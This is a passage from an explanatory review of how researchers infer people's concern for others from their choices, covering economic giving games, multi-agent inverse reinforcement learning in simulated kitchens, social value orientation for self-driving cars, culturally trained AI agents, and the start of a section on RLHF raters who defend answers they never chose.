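λ measures how much a person cares about the group, and δ how much of that concern goes to whoever has least. The formula never treats another person's gain as bad, so it cannot explain why Ana refuses the $2.

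In one of Charness and Rabin's tests, people chose either 400 points for each player or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. The table shows what each formula predicts for someone who makes no errors.

| Formula | Dividing $10 as dictator | Refuses $2 out of $10 | Gives up 25 points so that the other gains 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Gives nothing | Never | Never |
| Altruism weight | Gives everything if w > 1, otherwise nothing | If w < −1/4 | If w > 1/14 |
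| Fehr–Schmidt | Gives half if guilt > 1/2, otherwise nothing | If envy > 1/3 | Never |
| Charness–Rabin | Gives half if λ(1 + δ) > 1, otherwise nothing | Never | If λ(1 − δ) > 1/14 |

Half of the participants gave up the 25 points, which is evidence that inequality aversion doesn't explain everyone's choices. In another task, 69% let the other player have 750 instead of 400 when this cost them nothing. Fehr and Charness point out that this choice is also consistent with selfishness, since a selfish person would be indifferent between the two options. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of such models, reports that concern for social welfare accounted for 97% of the data in Charness and Rabin's dictator games.

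The participants in these experiments were students, and the results depend on who takes part. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel also found more support for Charness and Rabin's formula than for inequality aversion, but their participants were about 380 students of economics and business. In a later study that Fehr and Charness describe, most economics and business students put the total payoff above equality, while students of other subjects and junior bank employees tended to put equality first.

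### Caring people who behave selfishly

In some games, people who care about others behave as if they did not. Fehr and Charness describe a version of the ultimatum game with two competing responders. If only one accepts the offer, that responder gets the offered share, and if both accept, the experimenter picks one at random to receive it. Suppose both responders dislike inequality so much that they would refuse anything below 40% in the ordinary game, and the proposer offers 3%. A responder who expects the other to accept cannot prevent the unequal outcome. By refusing, she would only lose her chance of getting the 3%, so she accepts.

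An analyst who saw only this game would conclude that both responders were selfish. Public goods games can mislead in a similar way, because someone who contributes while others hold back ends up with less than they do. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under certain conditions, one selfish player is enough to make everyone else contribute nothing, even if the others care a great deal about fairness. Low contributions in the last round are therefore poor evidence that people have stopped caring. To infer a person's values from such a game, an analyst also needs to know what that person expects the others to do.

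### Is giving a mistake?

The refusals and gifts could still be errors. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this by checking whether people's giving is consistent. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide with an anonymous partner, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. In one question a token might be worth one point to the student and two to the partner, and in another three points to the student and one to the partner. Each student answered eight or eleven questions.

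GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is a test for contradictions in a person's choices. Suppose Ana chooses $6 for herself and $4 for Ben when she could have chosen $5 each. Later she chooses $5 each when she could have chosen the $6 and $4 with money left over. If she prefers more money for either of them to less, no ranking of the outcomes can explain both choices. If a person's choices contain no such contradiction, even across a chain of several choices, some stable reward function could have produced them all.

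Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves, and only three did so seriously. The test was fairly demanding, since a computer choosing at random contradicted itself 78% of the time with eight questions and 95% with eleven. Andreoni and Miller also built artificial students by drawing each answer from a different real student. About 76% of these contradicted themselves on the eight questions, so the real students' consistency came from each having their own stable way of choosing.

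The students differed a lot in how they divided the tokens. About 23% were perfectly selfish, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% gave every token to whoever would get more from it. The rest came close to one of these patterns. An altruism weight averaged over the whole group would describe few of them.

One comparison in the data is evidence against the idea that giving is a selfish person's random error. When a token was worth one point to either player, students passed on an average of 14.6 out of 60. When it was worth two points to the partner and still one to the student, they passed on 19.4. Students gave up one point per token in both questions, so a selfish person who sometimes made mistakes would have given the same amount in each, whereas the students responded to how much their partners stood to gain.

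Spite can be fairly consistent too. Andreoni and Miller fixed both players' payoffs in points, then asked 34 of the students to choose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 points whose partner had 130 could choose 10 cents, which gave the student $1 and the partner $13, or a lower value such as 6 cents, which gave them $0.60 and $7.80. Eight students, or 23%, gave up money in this way at least once, mostly when they had fewer points than their partner. A stable reward function could explain the choices of four of these eight.

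But consistency does not prove that a student cared about the partner. A student who gave away a quarter of the tokens every time out of habit, without thinking of the partner, would also have passed the test. So would a student with a bias in the same direction on every question. Andreoni and Miller kept the wording and the degree of anonymity the same, and they expected changes in these to shift people's preferences.

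### Telling altruism from dislike of inequality

In Ana's original choice, an altruism weight of 0.75 made the gift ($6 for her and $8 for Ben) worth 2 more to her than keeping all $10. Suppose instead that her altruism weight is zero and her envy and guilt weights are both 0.75. Keeping the money is then worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and the gift is worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, which is again 2 more. The probability that she chooses the gift is therefore 88% under both accounts.

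A different choice can separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. Suppose Ben has $8, which is already more than Ana has, and Ana can pay $1 to raise his amount to $20. She would pay if she were altruistic but refuse if she disliked inequality, because paying would widen the gap. An ordinary dictator game doesn't offer this choice. The total is fixed, so every dollar the dictator gives, up to half, both helps the other player and narrows the gap.

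Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. Participants chose between two options, each with a payoff of 1 to 5 for themselves and for another player, drawn at random from all 625 possible combinations. They also took turns predicting the other player's choices. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions (economists' term for reward functions), penalising complexity. The best had seven parameters: weights on one's own payoff, the other's payoff, envy and guilt, and three exponents that let large amounts count more or less than in proportion to their size.

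In an initial test on simulated people, the altruism weights inferred after 24 observed choices had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. In the data from real people, most placed a positive weight on a stranger's payoff but valued their own about nine times as much.

That ratio depends on how one averages. An earlier version of the paper, which compared 476 functions, calculated it from 30 of 73 participants, after leaving out those with negative weights. On average, these 30 put about 75% of the combined weight on their own payoff, a ratio of three to one. The average ratio is higher because a few people with altruism weights near zero have very large ratios. The ratio also excludes any concern for others that the formula counts separately as guilt.

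Stanley and colleagues conclude that antisocial preferences are more common than earlier estimates suggested, but their data are not enough to determine how common. In the earlier version, about half of the participants had a negative altruism weight, which is hard to reconcile with the revised finding that most people have a positive one. The participants were mostly unpaid and from Western, educated backgrounds. They met the same partners repeatedly, so some of the apparent spite may have been retaliation for an earlier choice. The payoffs were never negative, so the experiment did not test how people would share a loss.

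The guilt weights were larger than the envy weights, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The participants expected others to feel more envy than guilt. A meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, summarised by Fehr and Charness, combined 297 estimates and found an average envy weight of 0.43 and an average guilt weight of 0.34. In dictator games alone, however, guilt averaged 0.39 and envy 0.27, so the result is less unusual than it looks. In games where players respond to each other, envy averaged 0.73 and guilt 0.21.

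If these weights measured only how people feel about unequal payoffs, they should not depend so much on the game. They probably vary because a responder who refuses $2 is also punishing the proposer for a greedy offer. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but left them out to keep the model simple. This omission could lead an AI to infer from Ana's refusal that she would pay to make any richer stranger poorer, when she only wanted to punish someone who had treated her badly.

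### How the situation changes generosity

Generosity also varies with details that leave the payoffs unchanged. In a double-blind experiment, not even the experimenter can find out who gave what. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% when a token was worth the same to both players, while two double-blind studies that they cite found averages of 9% and 15%. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that some people give partly because somebody might find out how much they gave.

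In 2007, John List published dictator games in which the dictator could take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer people gave anything when taking was possible. Someone who cares only about the final payoffs and prefers giving $2 to giving $1 or nothing would normally still give $2 when the option to take is added. List's results suggest that people judge a gift by comparing it with the other options. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous option, but decent when the dictator could have taken the other player's money.

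Engel reported in a meta-analysis that an option to take had no statistically significant effect on giving. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014 and confirmed most of Engel's results, but found that an option to take substantially reduces giving.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed in 2007 that many people also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In their basic game, a dictator chose either $6 for herself and $1 for the other player, or $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, the dictator's own options were still $6 and $5, but a coin toss had decided which one gave the other player $5 and which gave $1. She could find out at no cost by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click. When the payoffs were the same as in the basic game, fewer than half chose the equal split.

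Someone who chooses the equal split in the basic game for the other player's sake has an altruism weight above 0.25, because she gives up $1 so that the other gains $4. She should always click to see the other player's payoff. If her weight is 0.75, looking is worth $1 to her on average, because half of the time it lets her choose an outcome worth $2 more. Some people therefore acted as though they cared about the other player's payoff only when they could not avoid knowing it.

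In 2017, Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele proposed an explanation that Fehr (2025), in *Corrigendum*, calls clean and convincing. In their theory, people want to think of themselves as kind. Someone who is only weakly altruistic can take the $6 and still see herself that way, as long as she does not know what it costs the other player. Like the simulated drivers who overlooked ice, she plans without an important fact, but unlike them, she has a motive for overlooking it.

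### Motives behind a gift

These results are consistent with several reasons for Ana's gift. She may care how much Ben gets. She may feel a "warm glow", economists' term for pleasure in giving itself. She may want others to think well of her, or may be following a norm about what a decent person does. Any of these reasons could lead her to give the same amount in the laboratory, but an AI that looks after her money while she is away should act differently for each.

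| Why Ana gives | If nobody will ever know | If each dollar helps Ben twice as much | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares what Ben gets | She still gives | She takes this into account | Help Ben, whether or not she hears about it |
| She enjoys giving | She still gives | It makes no difference | Leave the giving to her |
| She wants a good reputation | She gives little or nothing | It matters only if others would notice | Give where people will see it |
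| She follows a norm | It depends on whether the norm covers private gifts | It depends on the norm | Give what the norm requires |

The experiments suggest that no single one of these motives explains all giving. Warm glow alone would not lead students to give more when their partners gained more from each token. Wanting to look good to the experimenter cannot explain the gifts that people still make in double-blind games, and concern for the other player's payoff cannot explain why people decline free information about it.

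An altruism weight estimated from a single kind of game will usually combine several of these motives. Suppose an AI estimates Ana's weight from gifts that other people could see, then uses it to make private decisions for her. If she gave partly for her reputation, the AI will give away more than she wants. If the AI instead uses choices in which she avoided finding out what Ben would get, its estimate could be too low, because she might have given more if she had known.

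## Recovering care for others from observed behaviour

In the laboratory games, the experimenter decides what each choice is worth to both players. Elsewhere, an analyst who wants to know how much Ana cares about Ben also has to find out what Ben wants. Suppose Ana turns off the radio when Ben walks in. She may be doing him a favour if he dislikes music, or trying to annoy him if he loves it. Her choice may also have had nothing to do with Ben if she just wanted some quiet.

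Even when Ana is clearly helping Ben, her choice depends on her altruism weight multiplied by the benefit to him, so what it implies about the weight depends on the size of that benefit. If she gives up an evening worth 3 to her and the help is worth 4 to Ben, her weight must be above 0.75. If the help is worth 12 to him, it need only be above 0.25. Her choice also depends on what she expects Ben to do. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring each individual's rewards from recordings of several individuals interacting, names this dependence on expectations as a reason why the inference is much harder in social settings.

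Researchers have attempted it with simulated players, with drivers on a real highway and with people playing an online cooking game.

### Watching the same people with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend IRL to groups. They assume that each person acts on an effective reward, which combines her own reward with everyone else's:

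effective reward = own reward + w × average of the other members' own rewards

As before, w is the altruism weight. Only the others' own rewards enter the average, so Ana can care whether Ben gets his soup but not whether he is pleased about hers. The formula covers some familiar games. If everyone's weight is −1, the effective rewards always add up to zero, as in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If two players both have a weight of 1, their effective rewards are identical.

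Each person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, taking into account how the others behave. Economists call this pattern a quantal response equilibrium.

Suppose Ana works in a kitchen with one colleague at a time. Passing an onion lowers her utility by 1 through lost cooking time, β is 1, and she passes one to Ben on 73% of occasions. Passing must therefore be worth 1 more to her than not passing. At least three explanations fit that number, but they make different predictions about how Ana behaves with another colleague, Cara, and about Ben.

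| Explanation | Ana passes to Ben | Ana passes to Cara | Ben fetches his own onion, at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.5, onion worth 4 to Ben and 1 to Cara | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| Weight of 0, onion worth the same as above, but Ana enjoys passing onions (worth 2) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Weight of 0.25, onion worth 8 to Ben and 2 to Cara | 73% | 38% | 99% |

An analyst who sees only Ana's gifts to Ben cannot choose between these explanations. The analyst can test the second by pairing Ana with Cara, because someone who simply enjoys passing onions will pass them to anybody. The third explanation halves Ana's weight and doubles what onions are worth to her colleagues, so Ana's behaviour stays the same but what Ben does for himself changes. The analyst can therefore test it by watching Ben.

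Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. With a single group, Ana's own rewards stay ambiguous even if the analyst already knows her altruism weight. The analyst could, for example, add an imaginary bonus when the pot becomes full and subtract it when the pot is no longer full, without changing her best choices. How often the pot fills after a given action by Ana depends partly on her partner, so a bonus that cancels out with Ben generally won't cancel out with Cara. A new partner therefore helps resolve the ambiguity, as the second city does in the umbrella example.

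If the analyst observes each person in two different groups, and the partners in those groups behave differently enough, only one set of altruism weights fits the behaviour, and each person's own rewards are determined up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, as when Ana, Ben and Cara play a two-person game in all three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis find it remarkable that an unknown altruism weight adds no further ambiguity under these conditions. They admit that the condition on the partners is hard to check in practice, and that an analyst often can't choose who plays with whom.

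The proof assumes the planner is the Boltzmann formula with a known β, so it does not contradict the impossibility proof for unknown planners. It also makes two assumptions about how people relate to each other.

One assumption is that Ana's altruism weight is the same towards everybody. Suppose instead that she enjoys passing onions, is indifferent to Ben and dislikes Cara, with a weight of −1.5 towards her. She will then pass onions to Ben 73% of the time and to Cara 38% of the time, the same rates as the altruist in the first row of the table. If an analyst has to allow for likes and dislikes, each new partner adds an unknown as well as data.

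The other assumption is that people know each other's rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who are familiar with one another. If Ana wrongly thinks Ben has plenty of onions, she will keep hers, and the analyst will take her for selfish. If she is still finding out what he likes, her behaviour will change as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers the case of one person learning her own tastes, but here the analyst would also have to model how she learns everyone else's.

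Villin and Dimitrakakis need more than one group because they leave people's rewards almost unrestricted, but an analyst who knows more about the form of the rewards can manage with one. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, model a large population that draws on a shared resource, such as a fishery. A regulator charges people for using it but doesn't know how altruistic they are or how costly they find the work. Each person's effort has one part that responds to her own situation and another that responds to the population's average. The first part depends on the cost of work but not on altruism, so the regulator can infer the cost from it, and then infer altruism from the second part. This works because the regulator knows the charges it sets, and because the model assumes that everyone is equally altruistic and that costs rise with the square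 of effort.

### Inferring altruism in simulated kitchens

Villin and Dimitrakakis turn the theory into two methods, both of which use Bayes' rule. The direct method proposes a set of own rewards and altruism weights, calculates how people with those values would behave together, and checks how probable the recorded actions are given that behaviour. It repeats this for many proposals, which is slow because it has to calculate the joint behaviour each time.

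The second method starts by estimating how often each person takes each action in each situation, without asking why. It then prefers values under which that behaviour makes sense:

probability of the values ∝ prior probability × e^(−c × gap)

The gap measures how far the estimated behaviour is from a good response to what the others are doing, and c sets how strictly the method assumes that people respond well. In the better of two versions, the gap is the distance between each person's action probabilities and those given by the Boltzmann formula. This version took about 6 minutes on the main test, compared with 103 minutes for the direct method.

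The second method still assumes some rationality, though Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as assuming none. It treats values as more plausible when people come close to acting on them sensibly, much like the near-rational start in Shah and colleagues' mazes. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether the gap between how people act and how they would sensibly act on their values captures human irrationality.

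In the main test, four simulated agents played randomly generated games with 512 states in groups of three. Their altruism weights ranged from −5 to 5. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or spread over the four possible groups. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism weights, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
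|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, distance from the Boltzmann formula | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Behaviour first, largest gain from changing one's behaviour | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL, an earlier method | – | 3.313 |

When the best method saw several groups instead of one, its error fell by a factor of about 15 for altruism and about seven for players' own rewards. The direct method did nearly as well with one group, which is surprising given the proof that one group leaves the answer ambiguous. A likely reason is that Bayesian methods also use prior probabilities. In a separate test, Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards almost uniform, and the estimates of own rewards became no better than guessing. The direct method was also less reliable in four-player games, where it got worse with more data.

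When the number of recordings is fixed, adding groups has a drawback because each group gets fewer recordings. Behaviour was also hard to interpret when it was very random or almost perfectly consistent, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that some random error helps an analyst.

The second test used a small version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen to cook and deliver soup. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One valued delivering soup, one valued cooking it and one valued both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so they sometimes got in each other's way. Each method used 1,000 recordings to infer what the chefs wanted. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that acted on the inferred rewards, and varied its altruism weight from hostile to generous. They compared it with an ideal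 partner that knew the true rewards.

| Source of the AI partner's behaviour | Error in own rewards | Distance from the ideal partner's behaviour | Error in the remaining chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-first method, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Behaviour-first method, one pair | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded chefs | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

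The method given data from all three pairs had examples of only selfish and spiteful chefs, yet it produced a partner whose generosity helped the remaining chef almost as much as the ideal partner's did. With MAMQL, increasing the AI's altruism did not make the chef better off, and sometimes made things worse. An AI can only be kind to someone if it has correctly inferred what that person wants. If Ben blocks the pot to annoy Ana, a method that fails to separate spite from his own rewards may infer that he likes standing in front of the pot, and an AI trying to help him would then help him stand there.

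The last two columns of the table rank the methods differently. Copying the recorded chefs came closer to the ideal partner's behaviour than either method that used data from one pair, but it was the furthest off on the chef's welfare. A few wrong actions at the pot can matter more than many harmless differences elsewhere, so overall similarity is a poor guide to whether an AI will help.

Both tests used only simulated people, who followed the Boltzmann formula, knew each other's rewards and treated everyone alike, as the theory requires. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that recordings of people in different groups often arise naturally, for instance when staff change shifts, but they have not yet tried the method on such recordings.

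### Estimating drivers' concern for others from their motion

A self-driving car that wants to turn left across traffic has to guess whether an oncoming driver will slow down for it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, approach this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. They write it as an angle, φ:

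value = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both drivers' rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants to do better than the other. The altruism weight w is the weight on the other driver's reward divided by the weight on the driver's own, so w = tan(φ), and Ana's weight of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 37°.

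To estimate the angle, Schwarting and colleagues first use IRL on recordings of real traffic to learn how drivers trade off things like delay, comfort and distance from other cars. Then, for each candidate angle, they predict every car's path by computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. They treat an angle as more probable the closer its predicted path is to the path the driver actually takes. The self-driving car repeats the estimate as the drivers move and uses it to predict what they will do next.

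They tested this on 92 merges into heavy traffic on US Highway 101. In the baseline model, each driver treated the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lane. Modelling the drivers as selfish players who respond to each other reduced the average squared error in predicted position by 5%. Adding the best fixed angle for each merge raised the reduction to 18%, and letting the angle change during the merge raised it to 25%. The model with a changing angle therefore had about 20% less squared error than the selfish model. Because the errors are squared, the 25% reduction means the predictions were typically about 13% closer to the car's true position.

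These predictions are useful to a self-driving car, but the angles behind them vary in ways we wouldn't expect from a measure of how much someone cares about others. In one merge, the estimate for the driver in the main lane starts out selfish, when the driver leaves no gap. It becomes more prosocial a few seconds later as the driver drops back, then selfish again once the other car is in. If altruism is a lasting part of what someone values, it should not come and go within seconds. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. The same person may merge on one trip and be in the main lane on the next, so the difference probably comes more from the merging lane ending than from the drivers' characters.

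Another limit is that a driver on an empty road gives no evidence about altruism, however long the recording. In a simulated merge where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was vague until the cars came close enough to affect each other. It then settled quickly on the right value and drifted away afterwards.

Later work has explained why people might yield without caring about the other driver. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) reports that drivers who dislike risk are more likely to yield to those who seek it. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), two simulated drivers start in the same conditions and want to go at the same speed, but the one who tolerates less risk slows down first and lets the other through. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) fits a model of this kind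 to pairs of people merging in a driving simulator. The model consists of communication, a plan, beliefs about the other car and a perception of risk, with no term for the other driver's benefit.

Suppose Ana loses 1 unit of utility to delay when she brakes to let Ben in. If she is selfish but thinks that not braking carries a 2% risk of a crash in which she would lose 100, braking saves her 2 on average, for a net gain of 1. If she has an altruism weight of 0.5, thinks the risk is only 0.5%, and getting in safely is worth 3 to Ben, she gains 0.5 from her own safety and 1.5 from his benefit. The net gain is the same, so both versions of Ana brake equally often. An analyst could learn more by watching her when traffic is at a standstill, where letting someone in delays her but hardly affects her safety.

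Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, object to dividing rewards into one's own and the other driver's, because avoiding a collision benefits both. They instead use an angle to weigh individual rewards, such as getting across quickly, against group rewards, such as keeping the cars apart. This makes the model easier to apply, but a high angle no longer implies altruism, since Ana also gains from avoiding a crash. In recordings of left turns across traffic, they found that turning drivers' preferences followed different patterns from those of drivers going straight, and that drivers sometimes use competitive moves to coordinate. For example, when Ben has slowed down to let Ana go first, both will get through sooner if she speeds up and takes the gap.

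*SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single angle also cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's outcome including their own, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. It adds that drivers usually can't see where others are going or why, so they can realistically be altruistic only about things they can infer, such as another driver's safety and comfort. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) uses separate hidden parameters for a driver's personal goals and cooperativeness, so a driver in a hurry isn't necessarily judged uncooperative. *SocialTraj* (2025) keeps the single angle but estimates a range of probable values for it, which it updates as the car moves.

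In Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, the angle has become little more than a description of movement. They calculate it from how far each car has just travelled:

angle = arctan(distance covered by the other car / distance covered by this car)

A driver who covers 1 metre while the other car covers 2 gets an angle of 63°, whether the driver is courteous, afraid or distracted by a phone call. In 36 conflicts on the same stretch of US Highway 101, drivers who yielded had more prosocial angles than drivers who passed. But Wang and colleagues used the angles as one of two criteria for classifying drivers as yielding, so this result partly follows from the classification.

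### Training AI agents on two groups' generosity

Cultures differ in how much people give to strangers, so an AI that learned altruism from one population might suit another badly. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI could learn a group's level of altruism by watching its members. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play another version of Overcooked.

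Each participant cooked onion soup in one half of a kitchen for 60 seconds while a partner cooked in the other half. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove and the partner's were far away. The participant could put an onion on a bridge between the two halves, which saved the partner a walk, but the participant lost time and therefore points. Unknown to the participants, the partner was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

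White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. Oliveira and colleagues trained one IRL model on each group, using recordings of what participants did after picking up an onion. For comparison, they trained a third model only on recordings in which the player shared the onion and a fourth only on recordings in which the player kept it. The reward function was a neural network whose inputs were 18 numbers describing the game, including the player's position, whether an onion was on the bridge and whether the partner was holding one.

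The model trained on Latino participants gave sharing a higher value relative to cooking than the one trained on White participants, and both fell between the two extremes. The order stayed the same in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

Oliveira and colleagues then applied the learned values to a different task. An AI agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. Both have unpredictable expenses at every step, but the AI has a much larger income. At each step, the AI can donate 1 unit or keep its money. The AI with values learned from Latino participants donated more often than the one with values learned from White participants.

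Much of this transfer came from the designers. They decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in the kitchen corresponds to "other agent has the resource" in the new task, and that "onions in pot" corresponds to "I have the resource". No other inputs carried over. In both models, the AI's own resource had a value of 1, while the other agent's had a value of 0.08 in the White model and 0.27 in the Latino one. The designers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The two models therefore differed only in how much they valued the other agent's money, so it is unsurprising that the one that valued it more donated more.

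The designers' definitions also shaped when the agents gave. An agent counted as having the resource whenever its balance was above zero, so the AI earned almost nothing for donating to an agent that already had plenty, but earned some reward for a donation that kept a poor agent above zero. Oliveira and colleagues observed that their agents tended to give when they had a lot and the other agent had run out. The agents did not learn this apparent sensitivity to need from the kitchen data. If the designers had matched "onion on bridge" with "money just given", the AI would have earned a reward for giving, whatever the other agent's balance.

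IRL supplied the two learned values, and it is unclear what they measure. They differ by a factor of more than three, although the groups' sharing differed by a factor of less than two. Nobody has tested the prediction on people, since no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues say the AI would be culturally misaligned if Latino and White participants did not differ in that game as the agents do. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who behaved differently in a trust game when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gifts. Values learned in one setting may therefore fail to predict behaviour in another, even within a single culture.

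Sharing also varied widely within each group. The standard deviation was 0.21 among White participants and 0.28 among Latino participants, so the difference of 0.10 between the group averages is less than half the standard deviation in either group. Both standard deviations are also larger than the corresponding averages. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, some people must have shared far more than average. An AI that assumed a particular Latino user shares 0.24 onions per soup would often be wrong.

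Culture may not account for the whole difference between the groups. About 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues mention gender and political views as other influences on sharing. Recent experience also affected sharing. In the second round, participants took the side with the distant onions, and the program helped a random half of them. Those who got help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. By then, the difference between the two cultural groups was no longer statistically significant. One minute of being helped affected behaviour at least as much as the group difference the AI was supposed to learn. Participants also received the same pay however many soups they delivered, so they lost points by sharing but no money.

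### Similar behaviour, different motives

Villin and Dimitrakakis could compare the inferred altruism weights with the true ones, because they had set the true ones themselves. Schwarting and colleagues compared predicted positions with real ones. Oliveira and colleagues checked that their models reproduced the order of the groups they had learned from. Only the first check would reveal a model that predicts behaviour correctly for the wrong reason.

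The models also differ in whether they represent the other person's wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula includes Ben's rewards separately, and the same values must also fit what Ben does for himself. Schwarting and colleagues' formula includes the other driver's reward too, although risk can produce the same movements. Oliveira and colleagues' model uses a value for "other agent has onion" in place of the partner's wants. Participants might have shared because they cared about the partner, enjoyed giving, followed a norm or wanted the calls for help to stop, and in every case the model would assign a value to the partner having the onion.

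An experimenter could help distinguish concern for the other person from enjoyment of giving as Andreoni and Miller did, by changing how much an action helps the recipient while keeping what the giver gives up the same. In the online kitchen, the partner's pot could sometimes be full, so that another onion would be no use. Participants who cared about the partner's soup would then stop sharing, while those who enjoyed giving might keep sharing. On the road, an analyst could look for drivers who make room for an ambulance more readily than for an ordinary car, although the law also gives them a reason to do so.

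For a self-driving car, the difference may not matter much. The car needs to predict whether the driver ahead will brake in the next few seconds, and an angle that summarises fear, habit and courtesy can be enough for that. An AI that acts on someone's behalf in new situations needs to infer the motive. If Ana lets people merge because she fears a crash, an AI that handles her money should not conclude that she wants to give more of it to strangers.

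### Judging others by one's own experience

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know each other's rewards, but people usually have to guess, and one way is to imagine being in the other person's place. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built artificial agents that do this. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it. It then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happening to them, and uses those estimates in a social preference such as altruism or Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion. This is a method for producing cooperation, whereas the other studies try to detect existing concern for others.

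In one of three games, five agents are locked in a room. At least three have to pull a lever at the same moment. Each agent that pulls it loses 1, and every agent standing at the door then gains 10. Purely selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Agents that judged others' rewards by their own experience did, and with some social preferences they reached the highest possible total of 17, matching agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

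The second game requires some agents to clean a river, for no reward, so that apples will grow for everybody. The most productive group knew each other's true rewards and harvested 1,530 apples, but the poorest of its five agents earned nothing. Inequality-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards harvested about 12% less and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Unlike the agents with true rewards, they also predicted what each agent was likely to earn next, so the result does not show that estimated rewards work better than true ones. In the third game, where agents must leave some apples so that more can grow, agents with true rewards harvested the most, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

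In these games every agent had the same reward function, so judging others by oneself was bound to work fairly well. Mohamed and colleagues also tried the river game with two agents that valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The agents that used their own experience still divided the returns more evenly than those that saw the true rewards. But neither kind of agent gave more apples to those who valued them more, so the test could not measure how much harm a wrong guess about others' tastes would do.

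Unlike an agent using IRL, one that judges Ben's situation by its own rewards does not have to assume that he chooses rationally, so his biases cannot mislead it about what he wants. But it also learns nothing from his choices. If it loves coffee, it will keep bringing him coffee that he never drinks. Mohamed and colleagues suggest combining this approach with IRL, so that the agent uses its own rewards as a first guess at what others want and corrects that guess by watching what they do.

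If people judge each other in this way, an analyst needs to model what each person believes others want, as well as what those others really want. Suppose Ana brings Ben coffee because she would want some herself. An analyst who knows that Ben dislikes coffee, and assumes that Ana knows it too, will conclude that she enjoys bringing people coffee or wants to annoy him. To recognise her kindness, the analyst needs to know that she thinks Ben wants coffee.

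## Studies of the people who rate AI answers, and attempts to correct their ratings

People who rate chatbot answers often didn't ask the question themselves, so they have to guess what the person who asked it would want. Developers who use RLHF treat each rating as a noisy measurement of a preference that existed before anyone asked about it. Several recent studies tested that assumption on raters.

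### Explaining a choice one never made

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly showed them the other face and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the same method on people rating AI answers. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset used in RLHF research. After 10 of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had supposedly selected, on a new page, and asked why they thought it was better. In four of those 10 cases, it was actually the answer they had rejected.

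Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% drew no objection. One participant chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be linked with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

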